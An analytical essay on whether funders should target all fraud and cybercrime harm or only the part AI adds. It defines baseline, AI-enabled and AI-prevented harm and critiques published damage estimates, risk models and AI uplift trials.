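# Reducing a whole class of harm, or only the part that AI adds

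## The choice and the quantities it depends on

Fraud, cybercrime and epidemics all existed before AI. AI can increase the damage they do when criminals use it, and can reduce that damage when banks, security firms and ordinary people use it to defend themselves. Anyone with money or staff to devote to reducing this damage can target all of it or only the part that AI adds, and these two aims lead to quite different projects.

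A charitable foundation with one grant to make against online fraud could fund a scheme in which banks hold suspicious payments for a few days while staff phone the customer. Or it could fund chatbot safeguards that detect fraudsters better, ban their accounts faster and refuse requests for scam scripts more reliably. The bank scheme can stop a fraud however the fraudster wrote the messages, while the chatbot safeguards help only if the fraudster needed the chatbot.

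Since 30 October 2024, British law has let payment firms delay an outgoing payment for up to four business days when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. The law targets authorised push payment fraud, in which the fraudster tricks the victim into sending the money. The test for a delay is the same whether or not the fraudster used AI. Under the *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, firms should use the delay to contact the customer or the police, and should hold the payment no longer than that takes. Delays can also hold up legitimate payments, and a firm that delays a payment owes the customer any interest and charges that directly result. Respondents to the regulator's consultation pointed out that a victim who has come to trust the fraudster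 may pay through another provider instead.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes the chatbot side. Over three months, OpenAI disrupted scam networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and banned their accounts. The scammers had mostly used its chatbot, ChatGPT, to translate, write messages and create content for websites and social media accounts. One centre, probably in Myanmar, also used it to assign desks and dormitory places. These bans also lose some of their effect, because large scam centres very often respond by trying to start again with a few details changed.

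### Definitions

To compare the two grants one has to say what each of them cuts. A *harm class* is one kind of damage, such as losses from online fraud, counted whatever caused it. *Total harm*, H, is all the damage in a harm class in a year, from every cause. "Stock" here means this yearly total, although an economist would call a quantity per year a flow. Three quantities determine it:

- *Baseline harm*, B, is the damage that would occur in a year if nobody used AI.
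- *AI-enabled harm*, A, is damage that occurs only because AI was available to the person or system that caused it.
- *AI-prevented harm*, D, is baseline damage that does not occur because somebody used AI for defence, detection or help.

So

H = B + A − D.

The difference A − D is the *net AI increment*, which can be positive, zero or negative. The ratio A/H is the *AI share*.

Suppose fraudsters in a small country would commit 100 frauds a year without AI, all of the same size. AI lets them commit 10 more, and AI tools used by banks and customers stop 4 of the original 100. Then H = 100 + 10 − 4 = 106. The net AI increment is 6, and the AI share is 10/106, or about 9.4 per cent.

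The 106 frauds that actually happen consist of 96 that needed no AI and 10 that did. A *general measure*, one that cuts harm whatever its cause, can in principle reach all 106, and payment delays come fairly close to being one. A *targeted measure*, such as the chatbot safeguards, can reach only the 10. It can reach all 10, though, and not just the net 6. If AI defences had stopped 14 of the original frauds instead of 4, total harm would be 96 and the net increment would be −4, so that AI would on balance have made the country safer, and there would still be 10 AI-enabled frauds for the safeguards to work on. This is why the AI share has A on top and not A − D. (A scam that exists only because of AI, and that an AI filter then catches, appears nowhere in the sum. It did no damage, so it is not part of A, and it was never in the baseline, so it is not part of D.)

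Harm counts toward A if it happens "only because" of AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) borrows a test for this from law: but for the model, would the harm have occurred? If a scammer translates his messages with a chatbot, but would otherwise have hired a translator and stolen the same sum, the harm is all baseline and belongs to B. If he would have stolen $1,000 without AI and steals $1,500 with it, $1,000 belongs to B and $500 to A.

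Official statistics do not separate the harm that AI adds from the rest. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which collects complaints from the public about internet crime, labels $893 million of $20.9 billion in reported losses "AI Related". That is about 4 per cent, but the share AI added could be higher or lower, and nobody knows by how much. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the label as marking complaints that referred to AI, and some of those frauds would have succeeded without AI. Other victims never learn that a machine wrote to them, and the FBI warned that its count could be too low.

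AI-prevented harm is no easier to observe. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. This is a company's estimate about its own product, and it compares numbers of uses, not amounts of harm. One scammer's message may go to thousands of people, while many of those who paste a suspicious text into a chatbot would never have paid the scammer. A three-to-one ratio of uses is therefore compatible with almost any ratio of D to A.

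Writers on AI risk use "baseline" to mean different things. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a GovAI report, proposes to estimate AI's addition by multiplying a baseline by an AI-driven percentage increase. Its baseline is the damage cybercrime does today, which already reflects whatever AI has added or prevented so far, so it is closer to H than to B. Koessler and colleagues note that for many AI risks it is unclear whether the comparison should be a world without current AI systems or a world with them, and in the latter case whose systems count. The question matters a good deal when a company wants to know what one new model adds. The foundation is asking about AI's part as a whole, so the natural comparison is a world in which nobody uses AI, though no one can observe that world.

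The amount of harm AI adds depends on the size of the harm class as well as on AI's share of it. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from shark attacks. A small AI share of a huge harm class can therefore deserve more attention than a large share of a tiny one.

### The case for cutting the whole harm

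A retired teacher who loses her savings to a fake investment firm is just as badly off whether a person or an AI wrote the messages. If the aim is for fewer people to suffer such losses, the cause of each case matters only so far as knowing it helps prevent others, and there is no reason to value preventing an AI-enabled fraud above preventing an ordinary one.

The baseline seems to be much larger than AI's addition, at least in fraud at present, and better known, though estimates of it are still rough. Lukosiute and colleagues put the yearly damage from cybercrime at about $500 billion, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also conclude that the data are too poor for anyone to detect AI's addition directly in such totals. A foundation that funds payment delays can at least ask the bank how many payments it held and how many customers then changed their minds.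 If it funds chatbot safeguards instead, it can count banned accounts but will find it hard to learn whether the people behind them stole any less afterwards.

The general measure's benefit also depends less on how much fraud AI adds. In the example, a delay scheme that stops one fraud in ten prevents between 10 and 11 frauds a year, and it would prevent 10 if AI had never existed. Safeguards that stop one in ten of the AI-enabled frauds prevent one fraud, or none if A is zero. The general measure still works if AI-enabled fraud grows, provided that the new frauds resemble the old ones. So far they mostly do. OpenAI found that most of the scam activity it disrupted fitted AI into existing playbooks, and Scripps News quoted the head of the company's threat intelligence engineering team as describing "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities". OpenAI has an interest in saying so,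 and it can only describe the scammers it caught. Still, a scam that ends with a bank transfer gives the bank a chance to stop it, whether a person or an AI wrote the opening message.

### The case for cutting AI's part

A large total is a reason to look at a problem, but it isn't evidence that more spending will reduce it. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that the world already spends roughly $100 billion a year on defence against cybercrime, excluding the cost of responding to incidents. The figure is rough because they took a midpoint of market researchers' totals and assumed that half of it went on prevention. With so much already spent, somebody has probably paid for the cheap improvements. The FBI credits Operation Level Up, one of its programmes against cryptocurrency investment scams, with reducing potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024, yet the losses that Americans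 reported to the FBI rose by 26 per cent between 2024 and 2025. They might have risen further without the programme, but a good general measure can work and still make little difference to the total.

General measures also tend to cover less of the harm than they appear to. More than half of the losses in the FBI's report involved cryptocurrency. A bank can hold a customer's transfer to a cryptocurrency exchange if it recognises the transfer as suspicious, but it cannot stop the customer from sending coins they already own.

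AI's part may be small but growing. If the 10 AI-enabled frauds in the example doubled every year, there would be 160 after four years, more than the whole baseline. Nobody has shown that real AI-enabled fraud grows nearly that fast. AI has been found mostly to speed up old scams, but that could still add a lot of harm. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 20 per cent rise in cybercrime would add about $100 billion a year in damage, and they think efficiency gains in existing methods alone could plausibly produce such a rise. They do not forecast that it will happen, but their calculation suggests that waiting until AI's part is large enough to see in the statistics would mean acting rather late.

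Few people need to act to reduce the part of fraud that AI adds. Koessler and colleagues argue that the risks from the most advanced AI systems, which they say include help for cybercriminals, could largely stem from a small number of decisions by the companies that build them. A measure against fraud in general, such as a payment delay, has to work at every bank, or the victim will go to another one. A change to a widely used chatbot reaches all its users at once, probably at little cost to a company that already monitors them. If AI's part has also had less attention than the rest of fraud, the first dollars spent on reducing it may prevent an unusual amount of harm.

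The weak point of targeted measures is that people can switch to another AI model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that people who abuse its models may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, so a ban by one company can be just an inconvenience. A defender of targeted measures would reply that this is a reason for several developers to act together, and that there are still far fewer developers than banks.

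### Uncertain amounts, and who has to choose

Both cases depend on quantities that nobody knows well. The usual way to compare measures under such uncertainty is by expected value, which is the sum of the values of a measure's possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A grant with a one-in-ten chance of preventing 50 frauds, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 5 frauds prevented, the same as a grant that is certain to prevent 5.

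When A is uncertain, this method uses its average value rather than treating it as zero. If AI-enabled frauds are equally likely to number 0 or 20, the foundation should plan as though there were 10, unless it has some reason to care about more than the average.

The answer may also depend on who is making the choice. An AI developer controls its own model and can refuse requests, watch for abuse and ban accounts. It can also raise D by making its chatbot better at recognising scams, but it cannot hold a bank transfer. A developer mostly has to decide how much to spend on the part of A that runs through its own product. A later section discusses how far the developer is responsible for that part.

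A government can regulate AI developers and can also change what every bank in the country may or must do. It answers to all victims of fraud, and also to the honest customers whose money arrives late when banks delay payments. The British policy note on the draft law, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, presents payment delays as part of a general strategy against fraud, and the law came into force within weeks of a requirement that payment firms reimburse victims. American politicians have divided the burden between banks and customers differently. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Give Banks Time to Investigate Suspicious Checks* (2026) reports a bill from Representative Young Kim that would allow longer holds on suspicious cheques and wire transfers. *GOP fraud plan* (Pape, 2026) reports that the Republican majority on the House Financial Services Committee backed slower access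 to deposited funds but declined to make banks bear the losses from scam payments that customers had authorised.

The philanthropic funder holds neither lever. A foundation can pay for research, a pilot scheme at a willing bank, engineers who build detection tools, or a campaign to change the law. It is freer than the other two, since it has no obligation to work on fraud and can move its money to a different class of harm next year. But it has to ask what would happen without its grant. If Congress is going to pass the bill on payment holds anyway, a campaign for the bill prevents no fraud, no matter how much fraud the holds stop.

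## Measuring the whole harm

A funder that can move its money between classes of harm needs to know roughly how large each class is. Published estimates for cybercrime run from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. Poor data explain part of that spread, but people have also included quite different things in their totals.

The figure of about $500 billion a year comes from Lukosiute and colleagues, who collected 27 estimates before making their own. Only seven of the 27 were totals published by others, and the remaining 20 were the team's own rough calculations from other people's data. According to GovAI's summary, *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, the work received extensive feedback but no formal peer review.

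### What goes into the total

Cybercrime has no generally accepted definition. Lukosiute and colleagues adopt a classification from the US National Academies that separates cyber-dependent crimes, which attack machines and data, from cyber-assisted crimes, which are crimes such as fraud that technology makes easier. Ransomware, which locks a company's files until the company pays, is cyber-dependent, and a fake investment website is cyber-assisted. Lukosiute and colleagues count only two of the classification's six categories, one for attacks on machines and data and one that is mostly fraud, because the damage from the others is harder to price.

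People who work on AI risk often use "cybercrime" to mean hacking, so the authors explain why they include fraud. Police forces worry about AI-enabled fraud and have already seen cases of it. Much of the harm from hacking also reaches ordinary people as fraud, when criminals use personal details stolen from a company.

The authors count direct losses (money that goes to criminals), response costs (investigating an attack and repairing the damage) and spending on defence. They leave out indirect costs such as lost business, stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations, and deaths or worse health when an attack hits a hospital. They also leave out victims' distress and the suffering of people whom gangs force to work in scam compounds. The United Nations estimates that there are around 120,000 of these workers in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia. The authors think that the harms they could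 not price may well exceed the direct costs. The total also misses more of the harm from some crimes than from others. For instance, it misses almost all the damage done when a spy copies a company's designs, even though their definition covers state espionage.

Including defence spending in the total is an odd choice when comparing measures. If a bank hires staff to phone customers about suspicious payments, their wages raise the total, even though their job is to reduce the harm. It makes more sense here to count defence spending as a cost of the measures and the remaining $400 billion as the harm.

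### From two surveys to a world total

The total harm is simple to calculate in principle. For each type of crime, one multiplies the average cost of an incident by the number of possible victims and by the share of them who become victims, then adds up the results. Censuses and business registers give the number of possible victims. For the average cost and the share who become victims, Lukosiute and colleagues prefer surveys of random samples, which also reach victims who never told the police.

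Their estimate for businesses starts from a British government survey of 2,180 firms in 2025. In the previous year 43 per cent of them had noticed a breach or attack, and 16 per cent of those had suffered a real loss, such as stolen money or files they could not open. The worst incident cost these firms £8,260 on average. Spread over all firms, including those that lost nothing, that is about $726 each. The authors then scale it up:

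$726 × 3 × 1.4 million × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $176 billion

The factor of 3 converts losses from the worst incident of the year into losses from all the year's incidents, and 1.4 million is the number of British businesses with employees. The factor of 1.8 adds government bodies, assuming that they lose money in proportion to their share of the economy. The factor of 32 scales the British total up to the world by economic output. The authors round the result to $200 billion and assign about $125 billion of it to putting things right after an attack.

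The 3 is a guess, and the total depends heavily on it. The survey answers imply about 20 attacks a year for the average firm that noticed any. If only the worst attack cost anything, the total would be about $60 billion, and if all 20 cost as much as the worst, it would be about $1.2 trillion. The authors think the total is nearer the low end, because a few bad incidents probably cause most of the damage. Also, fewer than 80 firms with 250 or more employees gave cost data, so one giant employer could shift the average a lot. The survey's publisher warns against extrapolating from its cost figures.

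For individuals, the authors use a survey by Breen, Herley and Redmiles, who asked about 10,000 American adults in the summer of 2020 about six crimes, including bank and card fraud, extortion, and goods that never arrived. The average loss was $49 per adult per year, of which bank and card fraud made up $38. The scaling looks like this:

$49 × 1.25 × 267 million × 3.8 ÷ 0.30 ≈ $207 billion

Here 1.25 adjusts for inflation, 267 million is the number of American adults, and 3.8 scales the US figure up to the world. Dividing by 0.30 accounts for crimes outside the survey, since the six it covered made up about 30 per cent of the cybercrimes against individuals in the FBI's complaint data when the survey appeared.

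By 2024 that share had fallen to 14 per cent, as other frauds grew. Lukosiute and colleagues list 14 per cent among their inputs but divide by 30 per cent in their formula, and neither number gives the $240 billion they print. Dividing by 14 per cent would give about $444 billion for individuals and about $740 billion overall. Either share can be justified. The 30 per cent share matches the time of the survey, so it gives roughly a 2020 total in 2024 prices. The 14 per cent share gives a more recent total, but only if the six crimes stayed as common as they were in 2020 while everything else grew.

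Defence spending accounts for the last $100 billion of the $500 billion. The 90 per cent interval, from $100 billion to $1 trillion, appears to be the authors' judgement and not the output of a formula. An interval that wide seems about right, given how much one guessed multiplier can change the result.

### Complaints in the billions, headlines in the trillions

People reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI for 2024 and $20.9 billion for 2025, when it received just over a million complaints. Both totals are far below $500 billion, mainly because they cover mostly Americans and only those who complained. According to the head of the FBI's complaint centre, only 10 to 12 per cent of American victims complained in 2016. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that multiplying the 2024 losses by 10 for missing complaints and by 3.8 for the rest of the world would give $631 billion. If 90 per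 cent of victims complained, an assumption they call extreme, the total would be about $70 billion.

So the corrected FBI figure can end up higher than the survey-based one. The FBI figure covers only direct losses, which make up roughly $275 billion of the $500 billion. The factor of 10 is probably too large, since people who lose their savings have more reason to complain than people who lose $50.

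The Consumer Federation of America has made a similar correction for 2025. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), it estimates American losses at $148.2 billion, over seven times what victims reported. It puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, also about seven times the losses that the FBI labels as AI-related. The federation seems to have scaled both numbers by the same factor. If so, its estimate gives no new information about AI's share, which stays at about 4 per cent.

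Complaint data also miss most of what an attack costs a business. The FBI recorded only $32 million in ransomware losses for 2025, from about 3,600 complaints. That figure normally excludes lost business, staff time, equipment and payments to outside specialists, and some victims report no loss.

The figures in the trillions have other problems. eSentire, a cybersecurity company, put the cost of cybercrime at $9.5 trillion for 2024 and published no method. Companies that sell protection gain publicity from large numbers, which is a reason for caution but doesn't prove a number wrong. RAND, a research institute, published totals in 2018 that ranged from $799 billion to $22.5 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues explain that two of its three models calculated what attackers could destroy or steal if every attack succeeded, without estimating how often attacks happen. One of these counted every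 asset as exposed, even a cornfield. The third model treated about 900 incidents serious enough to enter a commercial database as typical and extrapolated from them. That model's total would be about 22 per cent of the world's economic output. RAND had not set out to measure actual losses, so people who cite its totals as actual losses are mistaken.

### Where to draw the line

AI's share of a harm depends on which crimes are counted together, and even perfect accounts would not settle that choice. In an invented example, advanced intrusions into computer networks cost $10 billion a year, of which AI enables $3 billion, and ordinary online fraud costs $190 billion, of which AI enables $5 billion. AI's share is 30 per cent if only the intrusions are counted, but 4 per cent if the fraud is included. An advocate of AI safeguards will prefer to count only the intrusions and a sceptic will prefer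 to count both, so the choice of boundary can decide the argument before anyone has examined any proposed measure.

The pattern may be the other way round. In the FBI data for 2025, complaints that mention AI account for 7.3 per cent of the losses from investment fraud, but only about 1.2 per cent of the losses from ransomware, data breaches, malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and SIM swaps, in which a criminal takes over the victim's phone number. On these figures, leaving out the fraud would make AI's share look smaller. But whether a complaint mentions AI depends on what the victim noticed. A victim may realise that a video of a celebrity recommending shares was fake, but a company can rarely tell whether AI helped to write the code that broke into its server. Nobody seems to have measured AI's share of advanced intrusions, so it is too early to be confident in either direction.

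The size of a harm also depends on whether it is measured in complaints or in money lost. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) points out that the two follow different patterns. Phishing and spoofing, in which criminals send messages posing as a real company, produced the most complaints but about 1 per cent of the losses. Investment fraud produced 7 per cent of the complaints and 41 per cent of the losses. AI's share is 2.2 per cent of the complaints and 4.3 per cent of the reported losses.

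A fair boundary includes only harms that the same measures could plausibly reduce. H is meant to estimate how much damage a measure could reduce, so including damage that none of the measures can affect inflates the total. Cybercrime as a whole is too broad. A bank that holds a payment may save a customer from a fake investment firm, but this does nothing for a hospital whose files are locked. The FBI recommends offline backups and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) against ransomware, but neither helps someone who willingly sends her savings to a fraudster. A foundation choosing between payment delays and chatbot safeguards against scams should therefore start from the losses to scams rather than from $500 billion.

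A narrow class can pass this test too easily, so a class should also include all the damage that the same measures would reduce. Counting only advanced intrusions fails this second test, since backups and better logins also protect against crude ones. With the invented numbers, the second test would rule out the 30 per cent figure if crude intrusions added much to the damage, and the first would rule out the 4 per cent figure.

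In practice, the boundaries between classes of harm are unclear. Better network security prevents some fraud because fewer personal details reach fraudsters. Payment delays work better against scams paid by bank transfer than against those paid in cryptocurrency. Applying the test too strictly would put every measure in its own class and leave nothing to compare. It seems better to treat scams in which victims send money as one class, and to estimate each measure's effect knowing that it may reach only some of them.

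### Why the measured total is not the baseline

However one draws the boundary, a total measured today is H and not B, because criminals and defenders already use AI. Rearranging the earlier equation gives

B = H − A + D.

If H is $500 billion, A is $30 billion and D is $10 billion, the baseline is $480 billion. If H is the same but A is $10 billion and D is $60 billion, the baseline is $550 billion. The measured total is $500 billion in both cases, although AI has increased the harm by $20 billion in the first and reduced it by $50 billion in the second.

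Confusing the two also leads to wrong estimates of how much AI has added. Suppose AI has raised damage 20 per cent above what it would otherwise be, to $500 billion a year. The baseline is then 500/1.2, or about $417 billion, and AI's net addition is about $83 billion. The $100 billion that Lukosiute and colleagues calculate is instead the amount that a further 20 per cent rise from today's level would add.

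Their own total is not a clean measure of H either, because it combines data from different years. The survey of individuals dates from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots can have added almost nothing to the losses it covers. But banks were already using machine learning to flag suspicious card payments. If that counts as AI, then AI had already reduced the 2020 losses.

The growth in losses since an earlier year is a poor measure of the harm AI adds, because some of that growth would presumably have happened without AI. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. They then grew more slowly, roughly doubling by 2025. Subtracting the 2022 figure from the 2025 one would attribute $10.6 billion to AI, nearly twelve times the losses that the FBI labels as AI-related, although that label is also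 a poor measure.

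## Estimating how much harm AI adds

Growth in losses reflects AI's effect and everything else that has changed, so researchers have looked for more direct ways to estimate AI-enabled harm (A). They model how crimes succeed, run experiments in which people attempt a task with and without AI, and count cases in which somebody noticed that AI was used. Some of these methods come much closer than others to comparing the actual world with one in which nobody uses AI.

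AI companies also publish scores on tests of dangerous skills, such as the share of hacking exercises a model can solve. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that these scores are inputs to a risk calculation, not its result. A model that solves twice as many exercises does not necessarily cause twice as much damage, because the damage also depends on who uses it and against whom.

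### Attempts, success and damage

The standard model of a crime multiplies the number of attempts in a year (N) by the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the average damage when it does (h). AI can raise any of the three. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use this model in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which tries to express different companies' danger thresholds in a common unit. With 0 for the world without AI and 1 for the world with it, their equation for the harm AI adds to one type of crime is

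added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀).

One of their ten types of crime is phishing that ends with the criminal taking over an account. Without AI, they assume 80 million attempts a year, of which 10 per cent succeed, at $10,000 each:

80 million × 0.10 × $10,000 = $80 billion

They then assume that AI adds a fifth as many attempts again, or 16 million, and that 12 per cent of these succeed. The damage per success stays the same:

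16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

The 12 per cent applies only to the added attempts. If the criminals behind the original 80 million also used AI and also reached 12 per cent, the equation would give a larger answer:

(96 million × 0.12 × $10,000) − $80 billion = $35.2 billion

The $16 billion difference is what existing phishers would gain by getting better at their work. OpenAI found that scammers mostly fit AI into existing playbooks, which suggests that much of AI's effect could be of this kind, so omitting this gain is a serious flaw.

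A chance of success can be broken into steps. In the same paper, a phishing attempt has a 40 per cent chance of getting in and then a 25 per cent chance of making money, so its overall chance of success is 10 per cent (0.40 × 0.25). If AI wrote more convincing messages and raised the chance of getting in to 48 per cent, the overall chance would rise to 12 per cent.

All of these numbers are illustrative, as the authors say, and the 80 million phishing attempts are not a measured count. The authors took the $500 billion estimate of cybercrime damage and chose values for the ten types of crime so that the damage would add up to that total. They treat the total as the damage in a world without AI. It includes defence spending, which their method counts as damage from successful attacks.

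Anterola and colleagues estimate that AI would add $67.9 billion a year in harm across all ten types. They assume that the public could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. With a baseline of $500 billion, AI would account for about 12 per cent of the total.

Very little of that figure is based on measurements. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 runs. Anterola and colleagues use 60 per cent as the success rate for two crimes, ransomware and data theft against large companies, which together contribute $18 billion. They get 8.4 per cent when they instead multiply the chances of success at each step of such an attack, and they don't resolve the difference. Using the lower rate would reduce the $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

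Nearly all the rest, about $50 billion, comes from guesses that AI adds 10 to 20 per cent to the volume of common crimes such as phishing and simple malware. This $50 billion would remain in the estimate even if the model had failed the simulated attack every time, as every model tested before April 2026 did. So if the guesses are right, AI should already be adding about $50 billion a year, and the $500 billion presumably includes part of that. If AI increased the number of phishing attempts by 5 per cent instead of 20, the estimate for phishing would fall from $19.2 billion to $4.8 billion.

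The paper also sets the effect of AI defences to zero, so its figure is for what AI adds before defences offset any of it. This probably makes the figure too high even as an estimate of A, because AI filters will stop some of the added attacks before they do damage.

### Nine models and their estimators

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) put more work into the inputs in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model starts from a baseline with little or no use of AI. They drew these baselines from threat reports and past cases, and had a cybersecurity expert check them. The models split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes, and break the chance of success down by the steps of an attack.

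To estimate AI's effect, the researchers asked people to imagine that criminals had an AI that could solve a particular exercise from a hacking test, along with all the easier ones. People estimated how many attackers there would be and how often each step would succeed, giving a range with every answer. A computer then repeatedly drew values from these ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

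Seven of the nine models show more expected damage with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The proportional increase is largest for phishing, because AI helps attackers write personalized messages and gather information about victims. No single factor explains the increases across all the models, but the number of attempts per attacker is never the most important.

Expected damage falls in the other two models, which cover espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large enterprises. One reason is that the estimators expected AI tools of the time to mislead and hinder skilled attackers. A competent spy agency would presumably stop using such a tool, so the fall doesn't mean that AI makes companies safer from spies.

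The other reason is that estimators can overlook rare, very large losses. Suppose ransom payments are $1 million nine times out of ten and $20 million the tenth time, for an average of $2.9 million. An estimator who thinks AI changes nothing, but gives a narrow range around $1 million and forgets the $20 million payment, will lower the average to about $1 million. Murray and colleagues found that their estimators often did something like this when the baseline had a long tail.

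For eight of the nine models, the estimates came from the AI system Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the authors prompted to answer as five different imaginary experts. A human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The authors had approached 43 human cybersecurity experts, but only nine agreed to take part. Because a single model required 50 estimates from each expert, the nine worked only on the model of ransomware against small and medium-sized companies.

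The ransomware model that both groups estimated shows how much this choice matters. The AI's probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70 per cent. These gaps multiply together, so the human experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk, in places by more than a factor of ten. If the human estimates were more accurate, the other eight models may understate what AI adds. But the human experts made odd errors too. One gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without having looked at the baseline.

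Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions because the method is new and its inputs are very uncertain, which seems right. The risk models are more useful for finding out where experts disagree, since a critic can point to one estimate and propose another. The risk models are also a year old. Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 per cent of the exercises in Cybench, one of the two hacking tests they used. By July 2026 the best AI models solved about 93 per cent, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the test as too easy. Murray and colleagues also estimated the damage if AI could reliably solve everything in both tests, and found it significantly higher than at October 2025 capabilities. AI is still far from solving everything in the other test, BountyBench.

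### Trials with and without AI

Experiments can replace some of the guesses. In an uplift trial, researchers give AI to some participants and not to others, then compare how well they do. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that the result should be a ratio:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means that people did five times as well with it. People in the group without AI should still have search engines and other ordinary tools, because a criminal would have them too.

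Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in biology. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use.

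The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They blocked AI on the first group's computers, and only four people in that group later reported using AI to study. The trial is therefore a much cleaner comparison with a world without AI than any of the cybercrime figures. The models ran without the filters that normally screen out dangerous requests, so the trial measures what AI could add if those safeguards failed.

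The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Only nine people succeeded in total, so chance could easily have produced the difference. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to about 1.2.

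Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 85 per cent that AI helps at all. They chose this pooled analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

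The participants' chat records suggest why the benefit was not larger. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

This evidence doesn't establish that AI gave novices no help. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in safety research a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, so they want trials large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, such as a fivefold improvement. If a fivefold improvement is the threshold, Hong's trial is fairly reassuring about mid-2025 models, because an effect that large lies well outside both intervals. But both intervals include a doubling, so the trial offers little reassurance to anyone who thinks a doubling would be dangerous.

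Novices gain far more from AI on tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology tasks that needed no laboratory. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four sets with expert results, they also beat experts who had only the internet. Answering a question correctly is evidently much easier than making a procedure work at a bench. The AI models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so people might gain more from the same models with practice.

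No published laboratory trial seems to have used a model from 2026. Today's models cover more biology and make fewer mistakes than those of mid-2025, so the effect is more likely to have grown than to have shrunk, but nobody has measured the change.

Even a perfect trial would estimate only one of the numbers in the model, the chance of success. It would not measure how many people would try to do harm or how much damage they would do. This gap is serious for fraud, because a scammer with a chatbot may be no more persuasive in any one conversation but able to hold ten at once. A trial that scored single conversations would then find no uplift. To detect the difference, a trial would have to measure how much money people could obtain in a day's work, which is harder to do ethically.

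The ratio is also unreliable when hardly anyone succeeds without AI. If nobody in the group without AI succeeds, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that AI has given people a new ability. But even if 1 per cent of people could do the task unaided, a group of 76 would have about a 47 per cent chance of containing no successes. A single chance success in the AI group could then be mistaken for a new ability.

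### Counting the cases that involve AI

No comparable trial is available for fraud. The main official evidence is the FBI's label, which covers $893 million of the losses reported for 2025. The label is new, so that figure can't be compared with earlier years.

Estimating A from the label requires knowing how much of the labelled damage would have happened anyway and how much AI-enabled damage has no label. If 30 per cent of the labelled losses would not have occurred without AI, A is $268 million, or about 1.3 per cent of reported losses. If victims also recognise AI in only a fifth of the cases where it was used, by value, and the same 30 per cent applies to the cases they miss, A is about $1.3 billion, or 6.4 per cent. Both fractions are invented, and no survey or experiment seems to have measured either.

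The label also works badly when AI makes an existing crime somewhat worse. A victim who mentions AI will report the whole loss, even if the scammer would have stolen most of it anyway.

The problem will get worse as AI becomes common. Nearly every online scammer uses email or a messaging app, so counting those scams wouldn't show how much harm email or messaging adds. If all scammers come to use chatbots for spelling and translation, an accurate label would apply to almost every complaint, even if AI had barely changed the losses. A jump in next year's figure could mean that AI is causing more fraud, that scammers have switched to AI for translation, or that victims have read more about deepfakes and suspect AI more often.

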